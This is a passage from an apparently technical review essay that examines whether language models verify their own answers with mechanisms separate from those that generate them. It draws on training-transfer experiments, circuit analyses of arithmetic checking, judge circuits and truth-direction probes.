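It also undermines some evidence against the asymmetry. *From Solving to Verifying* (Wang, Liu and colleagues at Meta, 2025) found that training a 3-billion-parameter model only to solve problems doubled its accuracy at verifying its own solutions, from 16.2% to 32.9%. Adding a reward for verdicts raised this to 37.1% but left solving accuracy at about 38%. After training on solving alone, however, the share of correct verdicts was close to the share of correct solutions on three of the four tests: 58% and 63%, 21% and 20%, and 28% and 26%. This would happen if the model approved nearly everything it wrote. Its verification score would then rise whenever it solved more problems, even if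 it never learned to spot a mistake. Rejecting every solution would have scored about 62%, since only about 38% were correct.

Yang and colleagues avoided this difficulty by testing verdicts on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Models trained on both tasks were right 2 to 5 points more often than models trained only to verify, so practice at solving probably helps with verifying. But it may not explain the whole gain, because the jointly trained models also practised verifying on their latest solutions instead of a fixed set. *V1* (2026), which trains one model to solve programming problems and to compare its own solutions in pairs, found that joint training worked better with the latest solutions. A model's mistakes change as it learns, so old solutions give it practice at spotting mistakes that it may no longer make.

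The best evidence for the asymmetry comes from models that answer questions about images. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40,000 examples to pick the better of two responses to an image. Its score on two tests of judgement rose from 62.0 to 68.1, and its average on nine tests of reasoning about images rose from 43.2 to 45.8. Four other models, built from the same Qwen model but trained to solve problems, scored between 32.3 and 59.8 on judgement, all below the original model's 62.0.

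The order of training mattered too. Training a model to solve after it had learned to judge lowered its judgement score from 68.1 to 62.9. In the reverse order, adding training in judging raised the score from 57.2 to 64.9 and also made the model slightly better at solving.

This looks like a dissociation in one direction, but training on solving harmed more than judging. The solving-trained models also failed every task on a test of operating a computer, where the original model had scored 2.7%. Narrow training may erode whatever a model doesn't practise. If so, it is odd that training on judging did no similar harm to solving, unless judging also gives the model practice at solving.

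### Checking as practice in solving

A model asked to judge a solution may well solve the problem itself first. Zhou and colleagues, whose selection experiments were described earlier, observed verifiers doing this. When a verifier works this way, rewarding correct verdicts would also reward correct solutions.

Suppose a model verifies only by solving the problem and comparing answers. Let p be the chance that its own answer is right, and m the chance that, when its answer is wrong, it matches the wrong answer it is judging. With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions,

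share of right verdicts = [p + 1 − (1 − p) × m] / 2

If m is 25%, raising p from 40% to 60% raises the share of right verdicts from 62.5% to 75%. Reinforcement learning that rewards right verdicts would therefore favour better solving, though less strongly than rewarding right solutions would. That fits Yang and colleagues' results rather well, since practice at verifying improved solving by a fraction of what practice at solving did.

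The explanation also implies that practice at solving should improve a model's verdicts, because a better solver has a better answer to compare with the one it is checking. Chen and colleagues' largest model fits this prediction, but their 3-billion-weight model gave worse verdicts after training. That result fits only if the training also made the model less able to follow instructions for giving a verdict.

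Chen and colleagues favor the explanation that the model learns to notice errors as it works. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partly finished solutions to 1,545 problems and asked models to continue from there. The model trained to verify recovered much more often than the untrained model, while the model trained to solve recovered only slightly more often. This shows that practice at verifying teaches a skill that ordinary practice at solving doesn't. But a model that recovers from a mistake is using that skill to produce an answer, so it is hard to say whether the skill belongs to the generator or the verifier.

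In the image experiments, Wang and colleagues tested whether the model had merely learned to reason before answering. They rewarded a copy of the model only for using the required format, whether or not its verdict was correct. Its average on the image-reasoning tests rose by 0.7 points, compared with 2.6 for full training. They attribute much of the remaining gain to better perception, because choosing between two descriptions of a picture forces a model to look for details that are wrong in one of them. Better perception would help a model generate and verify even if it used separate mechanisms for the two tasks.

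An experiment could separate these explanations by rewarding verdicts that leave no room for solving, such as a single word given immediately. If the model still got better at solving, hidden practice at writing solutions couldn't be the reason.

### Training with feedback

A verdict that a solution is wrong doesn't show where the mistake is. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, trained a verifier to supply that information. A model can find a mistake more easily when it has a correct solution to compare with, so they gave one copy of Qwen3-8B the correct solution and had it write feedback. They trained a second copy to produce similar feedback without that solution, and also rewarded it for correct verdicts.

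They then used the trained verifier to train a generator. The generator wrote a solution, received feedback and revised its work, and the reward depended on whether the final answer was right. Only the generator changed during this stage. They had already trained it to solve problems until further training stopped helping.

The generator's first attempts improved, as well as its use of feedback. On problems that the original Qwen3-8B had solved less than 20% of the time, first-attempt accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. On problems it had never solved in 32 attempts, accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7%. The same amount of extra training in solving problems without feedback gave no improvement.

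The trained verifier contributed little to these better first attempts. When the generator acted as its own untrained verifier, its first-attempt accuracy on both groups of problems combined rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% with the trained verifier. The generator evidently learned from revising its own work, even when the feedback was poor. Because the reward was always for right answers, this is a better way of practising solving rather than a transfer from verifying to solving.

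Better feedback helped more when the verifier was also used after training. After 20 rounds of revision, accuracy was 43.3% with the trained verifier and 39.4% with self-verification. Training the generator to solve problems had improved its own verification only marginally, which is closer to what Chen and colleagues found for small models than for their largest. All these figures come from models with at most 8 billion weights, far smaller than today's leading models.

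### Verdicts that beat a vote

Under the single-score model, choosing among sampled answers by verdict should help about as much as taking the most common answer. Wang and colleagues made that comparison with their image model after it had learned to judge. It answered each question 128 times, then compared its responses in pairs until one was left. Averaged over five tests, the results were:

| Method of choosing | Correct |
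|---|---|
| Single answer | 54.9% |
| Most common answer | 58.3% |
| Original model compares the responses | 59.4% |
| Trained model compares its own responses | 64.0% |
| Perfect verifier | 93.9% |

The trained model's verdicts beat the vote by almost six points, and by eleven on one test of visual mathematics, so they must have picked out right answers that the model seldom gave. Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind in their 1.5-billion-weight model. Before it was trained to verify, combining its verdicts with a vote gave no real benefit. Afterwards, the verdicts improved on the vote by 1.2 to 3.4 points on three of four tests.

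This is better evidence against a strict single-score model than any of the transfer results. But a vote counts only final answers, while a verdict can also depend on the working. A single score for each complete solution might be higher for a rare answer with sound reasoning than for a common one with poor reasoning. The original model's verdicts were also only about a point better than the vote, so most of the advantage came from the training.

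## Circuits that compute a sum and circuits that check it

Training experiments measure what a model can do without identifying which of its parts are responsible. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) looked for those parts in four small open models. Two are versions of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights each, a general one and one specialised for mathematics (Qwen-Math). The others are Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion weights, and the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2.

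The problems are very easy, such as finding how many apples Jane has if she starts with 5 and gets 8 more. The prompt presents a solution, "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and ends with "The above reasoning is", so the model's next word is its verdict. The researchers put an error in the sum, in the final answer, or in both. The table shows how often each model both rejected a solution with an error and accepted the same solution without it.

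| Solution with the error | Qwen | Qwen-Math | Llama | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples. | 61% | 99% | 88% | 90% |
| 5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples. | 59% | 99% | 86% | 89% |
| 5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples. | 12% | 3% | 12% | 41% |

All four models gave the right result every time when the prompt stopped at "5 + 8 =". They were therefore far better at generating a sum than at noticing a wrong result that the solution repeats.

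The size of that gap is weak evidence by itself, but the contrast between a wrong final answer and a repeated error is hard to explain with the single-score model. Each of these solutions contains only one number that the language model would presumably not have written itself. In the repeated error, that number is the 16 after the equals sign, since copying it into the final answer is the natural next step. If the verdict depended on how likely the model was to produce the solution, both solutions should score badly. Yet Qwen-Math caught 99% of the wrong final answers and 3% of the repeated errors. It may have assigned a higher probability to the wrong sum than to the wrong final answer, but the probability would have to be much higher to explain so large a difference.

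### Finding the circuit

Researchers can treat a model's components as a network joined by edges, each of which carries one component's output to a later component. Qwen has about 85,000 edges for every token in the prompt, so patching them one at a time would take far too long. Bertolazzi and colleagues used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every edge at once:

1. Run the model on a solution with an error and store its activations.
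2. Run it on the same solution without the error and store those activations too.
3. Work backwards from the verdict in the second run to find how much a small change in each activation would alter the logit margin between "invalid" and "valid".
4. Score each edge by multiplying the two quantities:

estimated effect = (activation with the error − activation without it) × (change in margin per unit of activation)

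If an activation differs by 2 between the runs, and each unit of difference moves the margin by 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. This assumes that the margin changes linearly with the activation, which is only roughly true.

The researchers then built a circuit from the highest-scoring edges until it reproduced 99–101% of the full model's logit difference, which took between 100 and 900 edges. They repeated the search for eight wordings of the problem and kept the edges that recurred. In Qwen, this left 245 edges for detecting a wrong sum and 53 for detecting a wrong final answer.

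### Heads that compare digits

Most of the important edges were in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured which earlier tokens the attention heads there drew on. Qwen processes numbers one digit at a time. When the sum and the final answer were both 16, one head in layer 12 linked the two 1s and the two 6s. When one was 13 and the other 16, it linked only the 1s. The researchers found such "consistency heads" in all four models, along with heads that respond to mismatched digits.

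A head that compares two written numbers doesn't need to add 5 and 8. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore predicted that models relying on these heads would miss an error that appears in both places, and the results for repeated errors support this. They based the prediction on what particular heads do, and the general description of a model as a generator plus a verifier would not have suggested it.

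While Qwen processed a repeated error, the researchers also replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns from a solution in which only the sum was wrong. Qwen then detected many more of the repeated errors, and the other models improved in the same way. For comparison, the researchers did the same with randomly chosen heads. The experiment shows that the consistency heads can control the verdict, but it probably exaggerates how much they normally contribute, because the researchers multiplied the substituted patterns by 3.1 to 3.4.

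### A sum that arrives too late

Bertolazzi and colleagues use the order of the layers to explain why a model that can compute 5 + 8 = 13 doesn't use that sum to reject 16. The circuits for completing "5 + 8 =" were mostly in the higher layers, and a probe could read the correct sum from Qwen's activations only there. The model compares the digits earlier, around layers 12 and 13 of 28.

The order matters because a transformer layer can use only what lower layers computed, even when it draws on earlier tokens. If the 13 becomes available only around layer 22, a head in layer 12 can't compare anything with it.

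A reasoning model that redoes the sum in writing should avoid this problem. Once it has written "5 + 8 = 13", the 13 is part of the text and enters at the bottom layer like any other token. The explanation therefore applies to verdicts that a model gives immediately, without writing out the sum.

After reading "5 + 8 = 1", Qwen is about to predict the next digit, so its higher layers contain information about the 3. To test the explanation, the researchers took the layer 22 activations at that point and added them to layer 1 at the next token, where the prompt has a 6. They report that accuracy on repeated errors improved by "around 81%". This must mean percentage points, a rise from 12% to roughly 93%, because they describe the gap as effectively closed and a relative increase of 81% would reach only 22%. Qwen remained about as good at detecting errors in the sum alone. The same method helped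 Qwen-Math and Phi-3 substantially and Llama more modestly.

This is stronger evidence than the difference between 100% and 12%, because the researchers kept the question and the model's weights the same and changed only where one piece of information was available. The intervention may well have worked through the consistency heads, since a trace of the 3 in place of the 6 would no longer match "16 apples".

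The differences between the models only partly fit the explanation. Phi-3 was the best at detecting repeated errors, and probes could decode the correct sum from its middle layers. But probes also had moderate success in the middle layers of Qwen-Math, which was the worst at detecting these errors.

Larger models can also compute answers late. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), four of five models, one of them with 24 billion weights, reached the answers to plain arithmetic problems in their late layers in all 48 cases. Gemma-3-27B did so in only 22 of the 48. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) could read the correct answer to three-digit additions from a model's activations even when the model wrote a different one. So a model can contain the right sum without using it in its answer, let alone in its verdict.

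Larger models may still be less easily misled. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports that a mathematical error planted in written reasoning lowered accuracy by 58% in Ministral 3B and 35% in Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 7% in GPT 5.2. But the experiment measured final answers, and a model can reach the right answer without flagging the planted error.

Bertolazzi and colleagues go further and describe computing and checking as "structurally dissociated". The difference in layers is weak evidence for this claim. To complete "5 + 8 =", a model needs the result at the last token, where the top layers produce the output. To judge a whole solution, it must first carry information forward from earlier numbers, which lower layers can do. These tasks would probably have important edges in different layers even if they shared much of their machinery. The checking circuits also include edges in the higher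 layers, where the model outputs its judgment.

Demonstrating a dissociation would require switching off the consistency heads and finding that the model could still add, then switching off the adding circuit and finding that the model could still detect mismatched digits. The published experiments don't include these tests or a figure for how much the two circuits overlap.

### How much could be a bias towards "valid"

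Qwen was strongly biased towards outputting "valid" when an error was repeated. A model that always outputs "valid" gets none of the pairs right, so an accuracy of 12% could have very different causes.

Suppose a model can't distinguish right sums from wrong ones and accepts 86% of both. It would get 0.86 × 0.14 = 12% of pairs right. A second model that accepts 99.9% of right solutions and 88% of wrong ones would also get 12% of pairs right, but its d′ would be about 1.9, close to GPT 5.4's on basketball scores. Moving the second model's threshold to halfway between the two averages would raise its accuracy on pairs to 69%. The published accuracy alone doesn't show which of these models Qwen resembles.

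Phi-3's score of 41% of pairs is more informative. If a model's verdicts don't depend on whether the sum is right, and its two verdicts on a pair are independent of each other, it can get at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs right. Phi-3 must therefore have been using the sum to some extent.

A general bias toward "valid" can't fully explain the other models' verdicts either, because they rejected most solutions whose numbers disagreed. But a wrong sum might lower the score for "valid" only slightly, while a mismatch might lower it enough for the model to reject the solution. In that case, the model would contain some information about the error that its verdict didn't reveal.

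Comparing the logit margins within each pair would help settle this. If the correct solution nearly always had the higher margin for "valid", most of the failure would come from the threshold. The layer-22 experiment also needs a control, because any push towards "invalid" would help a model that could already tell the solutions apart but was too lenient. Researchers could add activations from a different sum. If those helped just as much, the improvement would not depend on the content of the added activations.

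### Checking a number puzzle

Comparing digits works well for checking whether a result equals a stated target, though it works poorly for checking the answer to the problem about Jane's apples. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a puzzle with a stated target, the CountDown game described earlier, in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the puzzle with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers and a fixed format. The trained model's output followed a very regular pattern. When asked to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, it tried one combination after another and labelled each result "(not 28)" or "(this works)". Because the output was so regular, the researchers could examine the model just before it wrote "not" or "this".

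When the model reached a correct solution, 33 of its 576 attention heads directed at least 10% of their attention to the target number in the prompt. Lee and colleagues call these previous-token heads because they attend to earlier copies of the current token. For example, when the model has just written 28, they attend to the 28 in the question.

The researchers then switched off all 33 heads whenever the model was about to judge an attempt, using 300 puzzles that it had solved and correctly marked as solved. The model almost always labelled its correct solution as wrong and kept trying. Switching off just three heads, all in layer 17, had nearly the same effect. These heads normally activate parts of the later layers that promote words such as "success". Switching off only those later parts made the model less confident, but it still wrote "this works".

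The heads compare the result with the target and don't check the calculation that led to it. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the model has to make 46 from 3, 87 and 38. It tries 87 − 38 − 3, which is exactly 46, but miscalculates the result as 113 and writes "(not 46)". The model compares 113 with 46 correctly, but because of the earlier mistake it rejects a correct solution.

Lee and colleagues distinguish this "context-based" verification from "prior-based" verification, which relies on general knowledge, such as checking whether Paris is the capital of France. They suspect that both kinds use similar representations, but their experiments cover only a puzzle whose target is in the prompt.

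The experiments also don't show that generating would survive without the three heads. The researchers switched the heads off only when a verdict was due, so the model could still use them while proposing and calculating solutions. Also, every test puzzle included a correct solution, so the intervention would have counted as a complete success even if it had only moved a threshold and made the model write "not" every time. Some evidence counts against this explanation. With the three heads off, the words that the model favoured after a correct solution closely resembled those it normally favours after a wrong one, so it had apparently lost the information that the numbers matched.

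Some form of this mechanism existed before reinforcement learning. When Lee and colleagues gave the original Qwen model five worked examples, it could solve puzzles in the same format, and switching off its previous-token heads again disrupted its verdicts nearly every time. The three heads that were enough in the trained model had a weaker effect in the original. The researchers suggest that training strengthened the mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

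The number three depends on how the heads are ranked. Ranking them by how much attention they paid to the target produced a different set of eight, and switching those off also disabled checking. Two other rankings produced sets of 17. In a general reasoning model with 14 billion weights, Lee and colleagues had to switch off 351 heads, and even then the model usually corrected itself. It would label a solution wrong and then write that it worked after all. Lee and colleagues therefore claim to have found a critical component of the checking circuit, not all of it.

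### How different any two circuits are

If researchers found that adding and checking used different circuits, they would still need a baseline. The circuits might differ only because circuits for any two tasks do, or because the search finds a different circuit each time it runs.

The usual measure of overlap divides the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in either. In Qwen, the circuits for detecting a wrong sum and a wrong final answer share 49 of 249 edges, an overlap of 0.20. But the smaller circuit has only 53 edges, so the proportion of its edges that are also in the larger one is 0.92. Bertolazzi and colleagues emphasise the second figure and conclude that one circuit handles both errors, though a reader who saw only the first might infer two separate mechanisms.

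Three other studies help show what counts as low overlap. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) compared circuits for the same task after randomly redrawing the examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared six tasks, including addition and science questions, and two methods of finding circuits.

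| What differs between the two circuits | Overlap |
|---|---|
| The sample of examples | 0.56 |
| The variant of the task | 0.30–0.66 |
| The search method, with the same task | 0.23 |
| The task, with the same search method | 0.56 |

The studies used different models, and some counted edges while others counted whole components, so the comparison is rough. Still, an overlap of 0.3 between an adding circuit and a checking circuit would be unremarkable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that even rephrasing the same input can produce a substantially different circuit.

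Anyone who disables a proposed verifier has to show that this damages verifying more than disabling another task's circuit would. Li and Subramani found that removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit did with one method, and by 5.4 points more with a second method. The circuits shared many large components that seem to matter for almost everything. When they looked at individual neurons instead, removing a task's own circuit did much more damage than removing another's, but the neurons involved varied greatly from one example to the next.

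Circuits can also look different but do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task. The model sees A B C D and later A B C, and has to continue with D. The researchers varied only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but edges found with one kind of token also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

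Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small models to use two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different components. The tests detected this difference, which makes finding none in the copying task more convincing.

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) used a similar transfer test on arithmetic. They gave five models the same expressions with different instructions. For 2 * 1 + 3, one instruction was to calculate the answer (5) and another was to spell out the expression ("two times one plus three"). The two instructions produced different circuits.

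To test whether each circuit could perform the other's task, they left its edges intact and replaced the activations on all other edges with those from a different expression. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. A score of 1 means the circuit fully preserves the model's preference for the right answer, and 0 means it preserves none.

| Circuit | Calculating | Spelling out |
|---|---|---|
| Found for calculating | 0.60 | 0.40 |
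| Found for spelling out | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Found for making verbs agree with subjects | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The spelling circuit did 80% as well at calculating as the calculating circuit, even though their edges differed. Surplus edges may explain some of this, because the transfer was weaker when Kisako and colleagues used the smallest circuits that could do their own tasks well. They also warn that a low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that two mechanisms are independent, since a few shared edges may account for much of the performance of both.

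Calculating and spelling out are both ways of generating an answer. If they produce different circuits for the same expression, then a difference between the circuits for "complete this sum" and "judge this solution" might reflect only the difference in tasks, and wouldn't show that the model is divided into a generator and a verifier. A better test would be to run the adding circuit on the judging task and the judging circuit on the adding task, with spelling out as a comparison.

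### Whether circuits explain mistakes

*The Validation Gap* sets out to explain why models fail, but circuits often reproduce failures poorly. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this mainly on a well-studied task for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The model reads a sentence that mentions two people, such as Sara and Courtney, and ends with "Courtney gave a bone to". It should continue with "Sara", and it picks the wrong name less than 1% of the time.

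With the rest of the model disabled in one standard way, four published or automatically discovered circuits made the same choice as the full model on 97.3–99.5% of the sentences it got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. The circuits captured how the model succeeds but left out much of what causes its errors. However, one circuit for completing Python documentation matched errors slightly more often than correct answers.

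Zhang and colleagues then restored selected attention heads that the best-known circuit had left out. The expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points. Some of the influences missing from the original circuit had little to do with the task. When the researchers replaced information about the object, such as the bone, with information about a snack, the expanded circuit switched to the right name in 107 of the 137 cases where it had newly reproduced an error.

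Bertolazzi and colleagues built their checking circuits only from pairs that the models had judged correctly. A circuit that reproduces almost 100% of the logit difference on those pairs may therefore omit something that matters when a model accepts a repeated error. Their explanation of why the models fail depends more on interventions in the full models than on the circuits. In those interventions, changing a few heads or supplying the sum earlier changed the verdict on the repeated errors themselves.

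## Whether one evaluator serves many kinds of judgement

If a language model contains a general verifier, the same part of the model should contribute to many kinds of judgement. An attention head that compares two written numbers is too specialised, because it does not help the model judge whether a sentence is grammatical or a review is favourable. Researchers have looked for a more general part in the circuits that models use to grade text, and in directions in activation space that separate true statements from false ones.

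### Circuits for grading text

Developers often have one model grade another's output, and the grade can depend on how they ask for it. Gemma-3-12B rated two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, then answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) suspected that models form a judgement in one part of the network and translate it into the requested format in another, and that the translation causes the inconsistency.

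They studied five models, with 7 to 27 billion weights, on five tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one sentence follows from another, how similar two sentences are, how helpful a reply is, and how positive a review is. Their method has four steps:

1. Pair a text that deserves a high rating with a text of the same length that deserves a low one.
2. Estimate how much each connection in the model contributes to the difference in expected rating, and keep the top 200 as the circuit. (A model that gives 4 and 5 a probability of one half each has an expected rating of 4.5.)
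3. Repeat the search with a prompt that asks for a label, such as "Yes" or "No", instead of a rating.
4. Call whatever the two circuits share the "latent evaluator", and the rest "task formatters".

In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference in rating. The shared parts were mostly in the middle and later layers.

Circuits for different tasks overlapped a good deal. In Gemma-3-12B, 61% of the components in the grammar and entailment circuits appeared in both, compared with 62% for entailment and similarity and 49% for grammar and helpfulness. Individual connections overlapped by only 16–42%, but random sets overlapped by less than 7%, and even two circuits for the same task, each found using half of the data, overlapped by 22–77%.

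This is less impressive given that Li and Subramani found 56% for tasks as different as addition and science questions, though with other models and methods. Feldhus and colleagues also traced circuits for two tests of knowledge. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for answering questions like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" contained 76–90% of the evaluator's components, compared with about 5% expected by chance. They suggest that answering such questions also involves evaluation, in which case the "evaluator" takes part in much ordinary question answering.

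The circuits found also depend on the search method. A slower method that tests connections one at a time found circuits that shared only 2–3% of their connections and 16–31% of their components with the originals, though this comparison used just ten pairs of texts.

### Removing the evaluator

Feldhus and colleagues tested whether the evaluator does anything besides judging by setting the output of its components to zero. In Qwen2.5-7B, these components were one attention head and nine of the networks that process each token separately. The table shows accuracy before and after. The figures in brackets are the average accuracy after zeroing the same number and kind of components chosen at random.

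| Model | Medical questions, multiple choice | Judging claims true or false | Completing a fact with one word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78 → 48 (20.3) | 81.5 → 84.0 (48.0) | 44.7 → 4.7 (3.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76 → 47 (22.3) | 78.5 → 47.5 (48.7) | 62.7 → 5.7 (11.5) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79 → 18 (55.7) | 80.5 → 79.5 (76.8) | 60.3 → 49.7 (62.9) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88 → 85 (63.0) | 87.0 → 81.0 (74.8) | 62.3 → 54.0 (53.9) |
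| Gemma-3-27B | 79 → 82 (80.0) | 82.5 → 82.5 (81.0) | 59.3 → 46.3 (62.3) |

Qwen2.5-7B lost 30 points on the medical questions. The paper still classes its evaluator as modular, meaning largely separate from its knowledge, because random removals did more damage. But the random removals left the model at about 20%, no better than guessing among four options, so doing less damage than they did is very weak evidence that the evaluator is separate.

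The control also draws components from anywhere outside the evaluator, including early layers, where removing one can corrupt the input to every later layer. Removing two random networks from Qwen2.5-14B left an average score of 63%, with a standard deviation of 31 points over three trials. Scores of 85%, 85% and 19% would fit those figures, so a single unlucky draw may account for the whole difference. Drawing random components from the same depth as the evaluator would make the comparison fairer.

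Gemma-3-12B does not meet even the low standard, since removing its evaluator cut the medical score to 18%, while random removals left it at 56%. Much of this drop came from removing three attention heads in the last few layers. Removing only those heads lowered the scores on three exam subjects by 14–18 points, while removing three random heads did almost nothing, so the control works properly here. However, removing the three heads hardly affected performance on true-or-false claims or fact completion. They carry information from the end of the instructions to the point where the model answers, so they may simply help it pick one of the listed options.

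The claim that removing the evaluator destroys judgement comes from a different procedure. Feldhus and colleagues replaced the activations on the evaluator's connections, one after another, with activations from a text that deserved the opposite rating. Ratings stayed fairly stable up to a point and then collapsed. When the task was to judge whether one statement follows from another, a single replacement was often enough to cause the collapse. But the search had selected these connections because swapping their activations should change the rating, and the paper describes no random replacements for comparison. The case for modularity would be stronger if an experiment removed the same components in the same way and measured the effects on both grading and knowledge.

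### What removal does to generating

The last two columns of that table compare verifying a claim with generating a single word. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the evaluator did not make verdicts on claims less accurate, but it almost eliminated the model's ability to complete facts. In the two Gemma models, accuracy on verdicts again held steady while completion fell by 11 and 13 points, and random removals did not lower completion at all. If the evaluator were a verifier, removing it should have made verdicts less accurate and left completion intact.

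These results don't establish that the evaluator is a generator, because the two tests use different facts and common sense is enough to judge many of the claims. Even under the single-score model, some disturbances will ruin completion but leave verdicts intact. In Qwen2.5-7B, random removals harmed completion just as much. Still, a general verifier should help verify facts, and the shared part seems to contribute little to that in most of these models.

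One-word completion is also the study's only test of generation. The models never wrote a sentence, an explanation or a solution with the evaluator switched off, so the study can't show that free generation would still work without it.

### Moving a judgement between formats

If the evaluator's judgement doesn't depend on the answer format, a judgement formed for a rating should also work for a yes/no question. Feldhus and colleagues recorded the evaluator's activations while a model gave a text the top rating. They then copied these activations into the same model as it was about to give a different text a negative label, and counted how often the label became positive.

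| Labels that flipped | Grammar | What follows | Similarity | Reviews | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 4% | no result | 0% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15% | 4% | 50% | 0% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92% | 4% | 5% | 31% | 41% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 1% | 97% | 1% | 5% |

Several figures are based on very few pairs, in one case eight. The transfer works in Qwen2.5-7B, but it flipped more than half of the labels in only 7 of the 24 tests. Even a flip doesn't prove that the activations contain a finished judgement, because they may also carry information about the better text itself.

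The paper attributes the failures to the formatters. For example, judging whether one statement follows from another has three possible labels, and the transferred signal may spread across them so that no label is strong enough to be chosen. But Qwen2.5-7B flipped 99% of those labels, while Gemma-3-27B flipped none on grammar, which has only two. If every success is taken to show a shared evaluator and every failure is blamed on the formatter, the theory can fit any results. Feldhus and colleagues acknowledge that a failed transfer could also mean that the evaluator's activity depends on the format.

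Their steering experiment is better evidence that different judgements share something. They averaged the difference in activations between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then added twice that average to the activations while the model rated whether one sentence followed from another. The average rating rose from 2.75 to 4.94 in Qwen2.5-7B, and rose to between 4.21 and 4.98 in the other four models. In Gemma-3-12B, random changes of the same size lowered the ratings in all 20 trials.

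However, the standard deviation of Qwen's ratings fell from 1.53 to 0.05, so the model was giving nearly everything a 5. The added signal could mean "this is good" or only "write a high number". A signal for high numbers would raise ratings if it came from another rating task, but not if it came from a yes/no prompt. When the researchers took the signal from yes/no judgements of similarity and added it while the models rated similarity, the average rating fell in two models, barely moved in two and rose modestly in one. The paper again attributes this to the formatters, but a signal for high numbers explains both this result and the transfer between rating tasks without a shared evaluator.

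### The search for a truth direction

A second line of research looks for a representation of truth in a model's activations. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks on activations to predict whether a statement was true. Burns and colleagues found a similar signal without labelled examples. As *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) explains, they used the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Marks and Tegmark then argued that truth lies along one direction in the activations, and that a probe trained on one set of statements works on others.

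Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that probes like Azaria and Mitchell's failed on negated statements. A probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" may learn only that the two names belong together, and would then accept "Paris is not in France". *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes Marks and Tegmark's own warning that such probes may detect features that merely correlate with truth. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed a fix in 2024 that uses one direction for truth and another that reverses when a sentence contains "not".

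Finding a truth direction does not by itself show that a model has a verifier. In most of these experiments, the model only reads a statement and is not asked to judge it. The single-score model also implies a truth direction, since its score should usually be higher for true statements than for false ones. The experiments are useful here for showing how many kinds of statement share the direction.

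### Wording and truth

A probe can appear to detect truth when the wording of a statement reveals the answer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared Marks and Tegmark's probes with classifiers that use only the letters and words of each statement. On most sets of statements, these classifiers did little better than chance. On two sets that compare numbers, they reached 97–99%, probably because a sentence that calls ninety-five larger than something is usually true. A high probe score on those two sets therefore gives almost no information about the model.

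The check came out in Marks and Tegmark's favour when the statements changed between training and testing. Garg divides the probe's lead over the wording-only classifier by the largest lead it could have had:

share recovered = (probe − wording only) / (1 − wording only)

When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the wording-only classifier got 49% right and the published probes got 97%. The probes therefore closed 94% of the gap between the wording-only classifier and perfect accuracy, (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = 0.94. Probes trained on plain and negated statements about cities and tested on negated translations gave a similar result. It is hard to think of a quirk of wording that would link the sizes of numbers to the meanings of Spanish words, so these kinds of statement seem to share a signal.

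The signal can also survive further training. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one direction on Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and translations, and applied it unchanged to 15 models based on Qwen3-32B. The direction's AUC on new statements was between 0.94 and 1.00. It would still make a poor lie detector, because a threshold strict enough to accept only 1% of false statements typically rejected half of the true ones.

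Unfamiliar wording weakens the signal. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to statements, reordered their words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. They then trained new probes on the altered statements, since a probe trained on clean text might fail on typos even if the model still separated true from false perfectly well.

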